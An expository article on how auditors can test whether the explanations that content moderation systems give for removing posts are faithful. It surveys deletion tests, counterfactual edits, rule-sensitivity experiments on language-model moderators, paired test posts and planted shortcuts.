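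A constructed example shows that the measures can disagree, but not how often they do. Some evidence comes from HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 posts from the social networks Twitter and Gab. Three annotators labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and marked the words that supported their choice. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared MRP and SRA, two ways of training a classifier with these marks. They used the models' attention weights as explanations. These weights indicate how strongly a model draws on each word while processing the text.

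In the original setup, MRP did better on comprehensiveness (0.479 against 0.417) and SRA did better on sufficiency (−0.013 against 0.067). The negative score means that the SRA model's confidence rose slightly when it was given only the cited words. Muscato and colleagues also ran "soft" versions of both tests, which partly hide words according to their weights instead of deleting them. MRP did better on both soft tests, so which model did better on sufficiency depended on how the test hid the words.

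This comparison involves two different models, so some of the difference may come from the models rather than their explanations. The researchers also report a strong negative correlation between comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Because a lower sufficiency score is better, this correlation means that explanations that do well on one measure tend to do well on the other, although the researchers interpret it as a trade-off. Particular explanations can still do well on one measure and badly on the other.

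### What US credit notices can teach an auditor

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures disagree because they test different claims. A reader could take the list "Ruritanian, parasites" to mean either that the post would have stayed up without those words or that those words alone would have been enough to remove it, and the list doesn't indicate which. Comprehensiveness tests the first claim, and sufficiency tests the second.

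Eight existing measures of whether an explanation names the parts of the input that drove a decision can be written as combinations of three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model responses count as agreement with the explanation, and how to combine the results. Anyone who picks a measure has to justify these choices for the setting in which people will use the explanation.

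Shanklin and colleagues' case study is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. The notice must give the "principal reasons", which under official guidance must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The paper examines a procedure proposed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo. The procedure compares the refused applicant with an approved reference applicant and switches the refused applicant's factors, such as credit history, to the reference values, one after another, in every possible order. A factor's contribution is the average change in the score when it is switched. The notice names the factors with the largest contributions.

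The result depends on the reference applicant. Shanklin and colleagues favour one who only just qualifies, because the refused applicant should learn from the notice where she fell short. One example in the official guidance also uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its researchers illustrate the procedure with a stronger applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every factor.

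Choosing which factors to name is harder when they matter jointly. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. A missed payment adds 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The lender's procedure splits the 4 points equally between the two joint factors, so a notice with room for two reasons names the missed payment and the inquiries. But correcting either joint factor would remove all 4 points. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use incorrectly, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

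Measuring the effect of correcting each factor alone would solve this case but create another problem. If either of two faults is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would appear to matter. Shanklin and colleagues do not settle how to treat joint effects, and they do not examine how to make the other two choices for credit notices.

### Justifying a test for moderation

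**Which altered posts to compare.** A useful comparison is a post that the policy only just allows, which is the closest equivalent of an applicant who only just qualifies. For the Ruritanian post, that might be "Greedy landlords are parasites. Send them all home." An empty message or a compliment would differ from the original in too many ways to show which difference affected the decision.

The clause on national origin also produces joint effects, since neither an insult nor a nationality violates it alone. If an auditor splits the joint effect between "Ruritanian" and "parasites", each might rank below a swear word, even though the two together add more to the score than the swear word does. An auditor who wants to know what would have kept the post up has a good reason not to split the effect.

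A statement of reasons explains why a platform removed a post, so an auditor could reasonably require that deleting the cited words lower the post's score below the removal threshold of 0.80. But if the post scored 0.81, deleting almost any word might be enough, so nearly every explanation would pass. As a control, the auditor could separately delete the same number of uncited words and check that the score stays above the threshold. The size of the drop is more useful to an engineer looking for faults, because it can reveal words that strongly affect the score without changing the outcome.

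An average can hide the decisions for which explanations fail. In *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (2026), Kong, Youssef and colleagues had GPT-4o label messages between industrial control devices as normal or critical. The model then copied out the parts of each message that supported its label. Keeping only those parts preserved 96 percent of the labels. Deleting them reversed 73 percent of the labels overall, but 95 percent of the "critical" labels and only 44 percent of the "normal" ones.

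Moderation could show the same pattern, because a post usually stays up for lack of a violation, and an explanation may have no particular words to cite for that absence. Auditors should therefore report results for removed posts separately from results for posts left up. They should also report results separately for posts about particular minorities, since the Commission's audit rules already call for attention to minorities when auditors choose samples.

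### When deletion leaves broken text

Deleting the insult leaves "landlords are. Send them all home," which few people would write. A classifier trained on ordinary posts may score such text unreliably, and the score might drop because the grammar is broken, not because the insult is missing. Comprehensiveness would then credit explanation A for a drop that deleting other words could also have caused.

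The soft tests that Muscato and colleagues used are one response to this problem. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) describes them as randomly blanking out some of the numbers that represent each word inside the model, depending on the word's weight. Every word keeps its place, but the model has probably never seen partly blanked words in training either. The tester also needs access to the model's internals, which a platform may not provide.

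Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, instead fill the gaps with fluent text. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose which words of the post to keep and which to replace.
2. Ask a language model to fill the gaps while leaving the other words exactly as they are. Half of the requests ask for words that preserve the classifier's label, and half for words that push it towards a different label.
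3. Run each new text through the classifier.
4. Fit a weighted sum to the scores, as LIME does.

Each explanation used 20 altered texts. One for the Ruritanian post might read "Ruritanian landlords are wonderful. Send them all flowers." If the classifier still gave this text a high score, the auditor would have found that the model wrongly reacts to the word "Ruritanian". LIME's deletions might never produce a sentence that shows this so clearly.

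Mihaila and colleagues tested the method on 150 texts, including 50 from HateXplain. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a word marked by human annotators above an unmarked word. A random ranking would score about 0.5.

| Method | Score on HateXplain |
|---|---|
| LIME | 0.336 |
| LLiMe, which paraphrases the whole post | 0.480 |
| Partition SHAP, which also hides words | 0.521 |
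| Integrated Gradients, which needs access to the inside of the model | 0.579 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.627 |

LIME-LLM did best, although its score ranged from 0.550 when GPT-4.1 filled the gaps to 0.659 when Gemini 3 Flash did. LLiMe produced no valid explanation for 86 percent of the HateXplain posts, probably because safety filters blocked toxic paraphrases, according to Mihaila and colleagues. An auditor who used a commercial language model to rewrite hateful posts could have the same problem.

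LIME's score is suspiciously low. Reversing its ranking would give a score of 0.664, higher than LIME-LLM's. Random errors caused by broken text should pull a score towards 0.5, not far below it, so there must have been a systematic error, either in the deletions or in how the comparison used LIME's weights.

More importantly for an auditor, agreement with human annotators measures an explanation's plausibility, not its faithfulness. A method that correctly reported that the faulty model reacts only to "Ruritanian" would lose points for ranking "parasites" too low. The HateXplain sample also contained only hateful and offensive posts that the classifier had labelled correctly, so it had no equivalent of the harmless post about a Ruritanian bakery. LIME-LLM offers a sensible way to create test sentences, but these results do not establish that its explanations are more faithful than LIME's.

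### The smallest change that reverses the decision

An explanation can do well on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness while citing a word that barely affected the model's score. For the faulty Ruritanian model, keeping only "Ruritanian" and "parasites" would preserve the high score, and deleting both would lower it. Explanation A would therefore pass both tests, although "parasites" had almost no effect.

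*Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) uses a stricter definition that excludes such words. An explanation is a set of words whose removal reverses the outcome, provided that removing only some of them would not. Under LIME's weights, deleting "Ruritanian" from the original post would lower the first model's score to 0.63, and deleting "parasites" would lower it to 0.57. Either deletion would reverse the decision, so each word is a complete explanation by itself, and A, which cites both, contains one word too many. For the faulty model, only "Ruritanian" qualifies.

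An auditor would need both of the first model's explanations to tell the two models apart, because "Ruritanian" alone is a correct explanation for either. Goethals and colleagues search for several explanations by hiding each word in turn, then trying combinations of the words that were not explanations on their own. They replace hidden words with underscores, so the model can detect that something is missing.

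They designed the search for language models that can give different answers to the same prompt, so it runs each altered prompt several times and compares the combined result with a threshold. An auditor could do the same with a language model whose moderation verdicts vary. In their study of prompts that sometimes led two language models to produce toxic text, the search stopped after five explanations per prompt and found an average of 5.0 for one model and 4.4 for the other. If moderation decisions have as many explanations, a notice that gives one smallest change will often leave out others that are equally correct.

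### How often do proposed edits work?

Hiding words shows what the decision depended on, but a user might find a rewritten post more helpful. Language models can write these alternative versions, and several studies have measured how often the changes reverse the decision. None of the studies in the table is about hate speech.

| Study | Decision | Type of edit | Decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
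| Mayne and colleagues | Whether a person earns over $50,000 | Any size | 97.1% |
| Mayne and colleagues | Whether a person earns over $50,000 | Smallest possible | 36.3% |
| Kong and colleagues | Whether a network message is critical | One part of the message | 23.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | Topic of a news article | Small edit, one attempt | 16.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | Topic of a news article | Repeated attempts with feedback | 97.5% |

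In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven language models to predict a person's income from age and education, and then to edit those details so that the prediction would change. They tested each edit in a new conversation so that the model's earlier answer could not influence the new prediction. They had also collected predictions for every combination of age and education, so they knew the smallest edit that would work.

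When the models could make an edit of any size, they usually changed far more than necessary. In a similar task about house prices, OpenAI's o3 often reversed a prediction that a house was worth less than $1.5 million by proposing the largest possible house with the most rooms and floors. Similarly, telling the Ruritanian user that her post would have stayed up if it had been about the weather would not show her which part of it led to its removal. When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest possible edit, the models tended to change too little to reverse the prediction. Across all the tasks, only 14.9 percent of these edits were the smallest that would work.

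In *iFlip*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) used a separate language model to edit texts so that a classifier would label them differently. If an edit failed, they gave the language model feedback, such as the classifier's confidence or the words that mattered most, and let it try again. With Qwen3-32B, the share of news articles that the classifier assigned to a different topic after editing rose from 16.4 percent for a simple one-attempt method to 97.5 percent for their method with combined feedback. But the edited articles' average similarity to the originals fell from 0.864 to 0.465, on a scale where 1 means that the two texts have the same measured meaning.

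An auditor therefore needs to know both whether an edit works and how much of the post it changes. Rerunning the model on the edited post shows whether the edit works, but showing that no smaller edit would work is much harder, because a post has too many possible rewrites to test. After testing an edit, a platform could honestly tell a user that it would have kept the post up, but calling it the smallest such edit would usually be a guess.

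### From influential words to the published rule

These tests are better suited to showing that certain features influenced a decision than to supporting the other three claims an auditor might want to make. For the Ruritanian post, an auditor could report that deleting either "Ruritanian" or "parasites" lowered the score below 0.80, while deleting any other single word did not. Another auditor with the same model and threshold could repeat the test.

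The tests give weaker support to the claim that the system applied its published rule, because the same two words would also matter under a cruder rule against any insult near a nationality. If the system removed "My Ruritanian neighbour called the mosquitoes parasites", that would be evidence against the platform's claim. Leaving the sentence up would rule out the cruder rule but no other alternative.

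To test whether the system applies the rule consistently, an auditor can use an explanation to choose which word to replace across many posts, but the evidence comes from comparing the outcomes.

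## Does the decision depend on the rule that the explanation cites?

Suppose the platform replaces its classifier with a language model that has the clause on national origin in its prompt. The model labels the Ruritanian post "remove" and quotes the clause. Both the verdict and the quotation are correct, but the model might have returned the same verdict without the clause. Its training data contained plenty of hateful comparisons between national groups and vermin, and it can pick the clause that fits such a post by matching topics. Deleting words from the post can't show whether the verdict depends on the clause, because it leaves the clause unchanged.

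The difference is harmless for this post, since the removal is right either way. It matters when the platform's policy differs from what the model learned in training. If the platform added an exception for quotations from plays, a model whose verdicts don't depend on the prompt would keep removing them and citing the clause.

### Changing the rule while the post stays the same

An auditor who can edit the prompt can run the Ruritanian post under four versions of the rule.

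| Version | Text in the prompt | Verdict the text calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "Do not attack people on the basis of their national origin." | Remove |
| Deleted | No rule | Unclear |
| Swapped | "Do not advertise tobacco." | Keep |
| Negated | "You may attack people on the basis of their national origin." | Keep |

Rule sensitivity is how often the verdict changes under such edits. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdict Without the Rule*, call their measure Output Compliance Sensitivity (OCS). For a model M, a case d, a rule R and an edited rule R′,

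OCS = 1 if V(M, d, R) ≠ V(M, d, R′), and 0 otherwise,

where V is the verdict. The average over many cases is the share of verdicts that changed. An auditor can calculate it without knowing the correct verdicts or seeing inside the model.

OCS counts changes in the verdict, whether or not the edited rule required one. Deletion is the hardest edit to interpret because a model may base its verdict on the clause and still reach the same verdict without it, since its training also favors that verdict. The swapped and negated rules are more informative because they require a different verdict on this post.

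### Five models, 20 domains

Sadhu and colleagues took their cases from OmniCompliance-100K, a dataset that pairs descriptions of real conduct with the relevant rule and the enforcement outcome. Their cases came from 20 domains, including data protection, financial law, and the platform policies of GitHub, Google, OpenAI, Reddit and X. They drew 200 cases from each domain, half of them violations where possible, except for one domain that had only 146. This gave 3,946 cases per model and 64,485 model runs in total. Each model received a rule and a case and had to answer "Compliant" or "Non-compliant".

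For the swap, they inserted the most common rule from another domain. For negation, they changed "must" and "shall" to "must not" and "shall not".

| Model | Changed after deletion | Changed after swap | Changed after negation | Accuracy with the rule | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.2% | 11.8% | 13.5% | 90.3% | 90.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 7.9% | 6.0% | 91.9% | 91.4% |
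| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.1% | 9.5% | 8.4% | 90.9% | 87.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.6% | 10.3% | 6.5% | 90.3% | 91.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 51.1% | 50.0% |
| All five | 5.3% | 8.2% | 7.0% | | |

Two of the models were slightly more accurate without the rule. A vendor could truthfully report 90 percent accuracy on these cases, but that figure would not be evidence that the model had applied the rules.

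Sadhu and colleagues compared these rates with chance. If a model answers "compliant" in a share p of cases under the original rules and a share q under the edited ones, and the two answers are unrelated, the verdict should change in a share p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) of cases. For the four general-purpose models, this expected share is between 48 and 50 percent, while the observed averages were 7.0 to 9.4 percent. None of 10,000 random reshufflings of the verdicts produced a rate as low as the observed one.

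That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the case stays the same when the rule changes and nobody would expect the two verdicts to be unrelated. It is better to compare the number of verdicts that changed with the number that should have. About half the cases were violations, and someone who breaks GitHub's policy has usually not broken a rule about electronic money, so a model that judged strictly by the swapped rule should have changed nearly half its verdicts. The general-purpose models changed between 8 and 12 percent of theirs, so the finding still holds.

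The negation figure is weak evidence about content moderation, because only rules containing "must" or "shall" could be negated, and platform policies rarely use those words. For example, "Do not attack people on the basis of their national origin" contains neither. The published totals imply that about 1,059 cases per model qualified for negation. Of the 1,000 cases about platform policy, roughly 85 would have qualified.

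### Cases that never needed the rule

A low rate could mean that the cases were easy. If a description makes it obvious that a company did something wrong, a model can answer correctly whatever the rule is. The same team found evidence of this in an earlier audit that used the same dataset, *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026). A simple program that weighs the words in a case, without access to the rule or the stated outcome, ranked a compliant case above a violating one 93 percent of the time. Results on such a dataset can't distinguish models that apply rules from models that recognise words associated with wrongdoing.

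Sadhu and colleagues also cut each rule off after 300 characters in the standard prompt, so the prompt could lack the operative words of a long provision even before anyone edited it. They acknowledge that low sensitivity can reflect missing information in such cases.

Llama Guard's average rate of change, 1.3 percent, mostly reflects its inability to do the task. The researchers replaced its 14 built-in categories of harm with a single category made from each rule, and it was not trained to work that way. With the original rule, it answered "compliant" in 98.5 percent of cases, and the expected rate of change for a model that gives that answer so often is only 1.9 percent. A platform that used Llama Guard with its built-in categories would have to test it with those categories.

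The rates also depend on the kind of case. Llama-3.3-70B changed 31.8 percent of its verdicts on ContractNLI, a dataset for judging whether a contract supports a given statement, compared with 8.1 percent on the main dataset. An auditor should therefore measure rule sensitivity on posts from the audited platform.

### When deletion made a correct verdict wrong

To exclude the easy cases, Sadhu and colleagues separately analyzed the cases that a model got right with the rule and wrong without it. Each general-purpose model had between 94 and 187 such cases, and only six were common to all four models. Swapping the rule changed between 73 and 78 percent of the verdicts in these cases. The researchers conclude that models follow the rule closely when it matters.

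The way the researchers selected the cases weakens that conclusion. The group includes only cases where the verdict had already changed when they removed the correct rule. Swapping in another rule also removes the correct one, so a second change is to be expected. Some cases may also have been close calls, where any edit to the prompt would have changed the verdict. When the researchers randomly reassigned the swapped verdicts within the groups, they still expected 67 to 72 percent to differ from the original, and only Llama-3.1-8B clearly exceeded its expected rate.

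Negation is a better check because the edited rule keeps the topic but reverses the obligation. Negating the rule changed only 33 to 52 percent of the verdicts in these groups, which contained 31 to 53 cases each. If the verdicts depended closely on the rule's content, most of them should have changed.

An auditor could avoid the selection problem by having people decide in advance which cases need the rule. As a control, the auditor could also reword the clause without changing its meaning and count how many verdicts change anyway. Only changes beyond that number are evidence that the verdicts depend on what the clause requires.

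### Looking inside the model and trying to repair it

An unchanged verdict could mean that the rule had no effect inside the model, or an effect too small to change the verdict. To tell these apart, Sadhu and colleagues examined the models' activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes a text. They averaged the activations separately for compliant and violating cases, and took the difference between the averages as a direction that separates the two groups. They then measured how far a case's activations moved along this direction when the rule changed.

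The average movement was between 12.8 and 22.9 percent of the typical score on this scale, which the researchers read as limited sensitivity. They add that information about the rule could be present elsewhere in the model. The percentage can also mislead, because the scores aren't centred on the boundary between compliant and violating, so a small fraction of a large score could be enough to cross it. In their illustrated example, swapping or negating the rule reversed the verdict even though the activation moved by no more than 7.9 percent. It would be more useful to compare the movement with the distance between the average compliant case and the average violating one.

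They also tried two repairs on the cases whose verdicts had not changed under any edit:

- **Quoting the rule first.** The prompt told the model to copy out the most relevant part of the rule before giving its verdict. Accuracy did not improve significantly for any model, and fell by 2.8 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B.
- **Steering the activations.** The researchers pushed the activations of two Llama models towards the compliant or the violating side while the model answered. No setting significantly improved accuracy, and some pushes towards the violating side lowered it.

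These failures are limited evidence, partly because accuracy on the steered models' unchanged cases was already about 92 percent, which left little room for improvement. More importantly, the researchers measured whether accuracy rose, not whether verdicts became more sensitive to the rule. A prompt could make a model depend more on the rule without raising its accuracy on cases that don't need one. The quotation prompt also supplied the full rule instead of only the first 300 characters, so it changed two things at once.

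The first repair still gives auditors reason for caution. A model that has just copied out the right clause appears to be applying that clause, but the experiment gives no reason to believe that it is.

### Citing the right clause and disregarding it

Latent Policy Guardrail (LPG) is a guard model built to deal with this problem. It receives a list of clauses and returns either "safe" or "unsafe" with the numbers of the clauses that the content violates. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) first tested three other models. They took content that violated one or more clauses, removed only those clauses from the list, and checked whether the verdict changed to "safe", as it should.

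It did so in 64 percent of cases for Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, and in 82 percent when the model wrote out its reasoning first. For DynaGuard-8B, a guard model trained to follow supplied policies, the figure was only 36 percent. Reordering the clauses, which should make no difference, lowered DynaGuard's accuracy by 7.4 percentage points.

Li and colleagues did not report the removal test for LPG itself, but Sadhu and colleagues ran it in their earlier audit. They started with 182 cases that LPG had correctly classified as unsafe.

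| Change to the list of clauses | Verdicts that changed to "safe" |
|---|---|
| Remove the violated clause | 44.5% |
| Replace it with a clause that permits the conduct | 7.1% |
| Add irrelevant clauses | 2.7% |

LPG correctly identified the position of the violated clause in 91 to 95 percent of cases, but replacing that clause with one that allowed the same conduct almost never changed the verdict. LPG may be finding a clause on the same topic as the content and treating the match as a violation, which would fit these figures. Such a model would cite the clause on national origin for the Ruritanian post even if that clause allowed attacks. Its log of cited clauses would look excellent, but an auditor could learn almost nothing from it about the policy being enforced.

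The 182 cases come from a test designed so that neither the rule nor the case is enough on its own to determine the answer. In one example, a rule lets a bank make simplified checks on dormant personal accounts below $1,000 and dormant institutional accounts below $5,000, and a second rule reverses the limits. One case concerns a personal account holding $2,500, and another an institutional account holding the same amount. The personal account case violates only the first rule, and the institutional account case violates only the second, so a model has to use both the rule and the case to get all four answers right. Guessing would get all four right 6.25 percent of the time, and LPG did so in 1.0 percent of 200 sets.

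Llama-3.1-8B got none of the sets right when it had to answer in one word, but it got 74.4 percent of a sample of 40 right when it could reason step by step. The failure is therefore not common to all language models. Models also gave one-word answers in *Verdict Without the Rule*, so the low rates there may not carry over to newer models that reason before they answer. A platform that uses a one-word check to save money has less reason to expect better results.

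Training on edited rules might make a model's decisions depend more on the rule it cites. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a guard model whose developers edit the rules in its training data, for instance by adding an exemption, and then recalculate the label, so that the same content is unsafe under one version and safe under another. It is hard to test fairly whether a decision depends on the rule. *SafePyramid* (2026) uses policies about fictional concepts so that models can't rely on what they learned in training. Yet Sadhu and colleagues found that they could predict most of its labels from the rule alone, without the conversation being judged.

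### When the policy contradicts the model's habits

Two studies come closer to a platform's situation. In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) asked two small open models to decide whether to remove or allow each of 500 tweets, with no policy in the prompt. They then added either a permissive policy, which called for removing only explicit dehumanisation, or a strict one, which called for removing any slur or offensive language. They counted how often the permissive policy led a model to allow tweets it had removed under no policy, and how often the strict policy led it to remove tweets it had allowed.

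Between 48 and 73 percent of these decisions changed, far more than in *Verdict Without the Rule*, so the supplied policy clearly had an effect. Barreto and colleagues treat the unchanged decisions as resistance to the policy, but some of them may have been correct. A tweet that dehumanises a group should be removed even under the permissive policy, and an inoffensive tweet should stay up even under the strict one. They report that decisions changed least on the clearest content, which would also happen if the models were following the policy properly.

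When Chance and Chang gave models explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory slurs, the models' justifications changed more than their decisions. This is a particular problem for audits of explanations because, after a policy update, a platform could show an auditor reasons that use the new definitions even though most of the outcomes stayed the same.

Ordinary accuracy tests won't show whether a decision depends on the cited rule. *To Jev or Not?* (2026), a comparison of hate speech models, points out that agreement with a dataset's labels doesn't show that a model follows the definition it was given. An auditor should choose posts where the platform's policy requires a different verdict from the one the model gives without the policy, and have someone decide beforehand what the policy requires for each post.

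### Exceptions and missing context

Rules in moderation policies can have exceptions and conditions. An exception for news reporting can override a ban, and some bans apply only if the user is celebrating violence. *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) breaks down public policies from Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok into 93 basic rules and 92 relations between them. Experts applied these rules to label 2,166 image-text pairs selected from public collections, covering sexual content, dangerous behaviour and graphic injury. Ten models then answered questions about separate steps of the moderation decision.

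| Task | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Identify which rules the case activates | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| Identify how the rules interact | 64.8 | 86.7 |
| Recognise whether there is enough information to decide | 64.5 | 88.9 |
| Decide once the missing context is supplied | 67.1 | 91.5 |
| Decide every version of the same case correctly | 35.4 | 84.2 |

The first four scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last is a percentage of cases. The human figures are the average for two experts on part of the data.

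LLaVAGuard-7B, a safety-trained model, scored highest on recognising prohibited content (83.7) but scored 4.7 on how rules interact and zero on relations in which an exception overrides a ban. If the Ruritanian post quotes a play, such a model might correctly identify the insult but fail to account for how the exception for quotations affects the outcome.

In the final two tasks, the image and text stay the same while the audience or purpose changes, for example from no stated purpose to medical education. Models often got individual versions right, but the best model decided all versions of a case correctly only about a third of the time. Supplying the list of rules and relations did not reliably help models judge whether there was enough information. It raised one model's score by 5.5 points and lowered GPT-5.4's by 3.8.

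RuleSafe-VL mostly measures whether models can answer questions about rules. A model could list the activated rules correctly and still decide on some other basis. A low score is more informative than a high one because a model that can't identify an exception is unlikely to be applying it. The tested models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so the scores don't cover the newest systems.

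### Paired posts for classifiers without a written policy

A classifier trained on labelled examples has no clause to delete, but an auditor can vary the feature that the cited clause mentions and check whether the decision changes. Unlike word deletion, this compares complete sentences that a user might write. For the clause on national origin, the auditor varies the attack and the nationality. The table compares the two invented models that removed the original post for different reasons, with a threshold of 0.80. "Freedonian" refers to another fictional country.

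| Post | Outcome under the clause | Model that responds to attacks on nationalities | Model that responds to "Ruritanian" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ruritanian landlords are parasites. Send them all home." | Remove | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| "Ruritanian landlords are wonderful." | Keep | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| "Greedy landlords are parasites. Send them all home." | Keep | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| "Freedonian landlords are parasites. Send them all home." | Remove | 0.90 | 0.20 |
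| "My Ruritanian neighbour called the mosquitoes parasites." | Keep | 0.31 | 0.89 |

The model that responds to attacks gives the right outcome for all five posts. The other model gets three wrong. It removes the compliment and the sentence about mosquitoes, and keeps the attack on Freedonians. Both models keep the post about greedy landlords, so an auditor who tested only that change would miss the fault.

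Five posts are too few to support a conclusion about the whole system. Combining ten sentence patterns with 30 nationalities would give an auditor 300 attacks, and the auditor could write a harmless counterpart to each. If the model misjudged only the ten harmless posts about Ruritanians, it would still get 290 of the 300 harmless posts right, or 96.7 percent. The auditor therefore needs to break the results down by nationality.

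The best-known tests of this kind are in HateCheck, which Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues published in 2021. It has 3,728 short texts grouped into 29 tests, 18 for kinds of hate and 11 for harmless contrasts, such as a sentence that quotes hate to condemn it. Many of the texts differ only in the group they name. Röttger and colleagues tested two research classifiers and two commercial ones, and found that the models relied too heavily on particular words and often flagged people who were objecting to hate. The accuracy of the research classifiers also varied with the group named in otherwise identical sentences.

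HateCheck uses a general definition of hate speech, so passing it would not show that a model follows a particular platform's policy. In HateModerate (2024), Zheng and colleagues matched hateful and harmless examples, largely from existing datasets, to Facebook's 41 hate speech guidelines and again found substantial failures. Adding some of the examples to one classifier's training data improved its results, which is good for users but also means that an auditor should keep the test posts secret.

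Paired posts don't work for every rule. The meaning of a reclaimed slur can depend on who wrote it, so the two posts in a pair might be identical. For the dataset that Chance and Chang used, annotators from the targeted communities had to assume that the author belonged to the group. A classifier that receives only the text can't apply a rule that depends on the author's membership, and changing the wording of the posts wouldn't reveal this.

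### Inferring the rule from past decisions

An auditor with a large log of decisions can look for the rule that best predicts them. Suppose the log contains 1,000 harmless posts that mention Ruritania, of which the platform removed 940, and 1,000 similar posts about other countries, of which it removed 30. The rule "remove any mention of Ruritania" predicts these outcomes far better than the clause on national origin does. The auditor needs posts that stayed up as well as removed posts, because a list of removals doesn't show how many similar posts the platform left up.

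In *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (2018), Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues used this approach on 2.8 million comments that moderators had removed from 100 large communities on Reddit. They trained a classifier on each community's removals and applied it to comments from the other communities. Where many classifiers agreed that a comment would be removed, the researchers read examples and described the norm behind them. Some norms, such as those against personal attacks and racist abuse, held in almost all the communities, while others held in only a few or one. The results describe what moderators removed in practice, regardless of the written rules.

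Several inferred rules can fit the same decisions, a weakness they share with the rule lists from GloVE. "Remove any mention of Ruritania" and "remove any mention of a country with fewer than a million people" might predict the logged decisions equally well. To tell them apart, the auditor would have to find or write posts on which the two rules differ, as in paired tests.

Policy changes also make it harder to tell which rule a decision depended on. *Case as Judge* (2026) presents a moderation system that decides on a new post by a vote over the labels of similar past cases. Moderators change the policy by editing the library of cases. In the dataset built to test the system, 10,000 of 50,000 posts received a different label when the policy changed. An auditor who mixed decisions from before and after such a change would infer a rule that the platform had never had. For such a system, the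 past cases that decided the vote would also be better evidence of its reasons than a clause added to the notice afterwards.

### Planting a known rule

In the tests so far, nobody knows for certain which rule the model has learned. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model on a rule they choose and then checking whether an explanation method finds it. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues did this for text classifiers in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2022). They inserted marker words into training texts so that the markers determined the label. After confirming that the model had learned this shortcut, they checked whether methods that rank words by importance ranked the markers highest.

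Some of the most popular versions of these methods did poorly even on simple shortcuts. A method that many researchers considered too simple worked very well for one type of model. The ranking of methods changed with the model and the shortcut, so an auditor can't rely on a method's reputation and would want to test it on a model similar to the platform's.

Engineers could train a test model to treat every mention of Ruritania as hateful, then use it to measure the errors of CLoVE's verifier and to test LIME. To test LIME, they would use it to explain 500 of the model's removals and count how often "Ruritanian" or "Ruritania" has the largest weight.

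The confirmation step is essential because training doesn't always plant a rule completely. When Barreto and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1,500 examples labelled under their strict hate speech policy, the model removed 75 percent of the hateful and 79 percent of the offensive tweets that it had previously allowed. These figures appear to rest on fewer than 30 tweets, but the model still allowed about a fifth of them despite the planted rule. An explanation that doesn't mention the rule could be correct for a tweet that the model still allowed.

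A planted word is also easier to find than a planted exception. LIME's word weights can't express a rule such as "remove insults to national groups unless the user is quoting a play". If the method finds the planted word, the auditor knows it can detect that kind of fault in that model, but would have to plant an exception separately to test whether it can detect that too.

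## Can a moderation model's own written reasons be trusted?

An auditor can also ask a language model why it removed a post. The answer usually cites a clause, describes the post correctly and looks much like the statement of reasons that the DSA requires. How much the answer reveals about the decision depends first on which model wrote it and when.

### Before the verdict, after it, or by another model

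A language model produces text piece by piece, and each new piece depends on everything before it. Reasons written before the verdict, known as a chain of thought, are therefore part of the input to the verdict and can influence it. But the word "parasites" may already have made "remove" the likely verdict before the model wrote any reasons.

| Who writes the reasons, and when | What they could reveal | What they can't establish alone |
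|---|---|---|
| The moderation model, before its verdict | Steps that fed into the verdict | That the verdict needed those steps, or that the model wrote down everything that mattered |
| The moderation model, after its verdict | Which features of the post the model still responds to when asked | That the written reasons match what produced the verdict |
| A separate decoder that receives the moderation model's internal numbers | Information contained in those numbers | That the moderation model used that information |
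| A separate model that receives only the post and the verdict | How a reader could justify the verdict | Anything about how the moderation model reached it |

If a model writes its reasons before its verdict, an auditor who controls the model can test whether the verdict depends on them. She can cut the reasoning off after one sentence and make the model answer, or she can replace "The post attacks a national group" with "The post praises a national group". If the model still removes the Ruritanian post, the verdict probably didn't depend on the text she cut or changed. The first test is easier to interpret, because in the second the model might still answer "remove" after using the post to correct the altered sentence.

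*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on self-explanations, doubts that the reasons a model gives after a decision reflect real introspection, because the model generates them by the same process as its predictions and has no separate information about how it made those predictions. The reasons could still be accurate, since they come from the same model and the same post. The paper also notes that asking for an explanation can make a model's predictions worse. If a platform requests explanations during an audit but not in everyday moderation, the auditor may be examining different decisions from the ones users receive.

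### A model that quotes the policy

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* asked models for their reasons after each verdict. The researchers collected 4,000 posts from Bluesky in four equal groups: random posts, posts the platform had labelled, similar posts it had not, and posts from verified organisations. Two researchers judged every post, and a third settled disagreements. They then gave the posts and varying amounts of policy text to ten open-weight and two commercial models that can process text and images.

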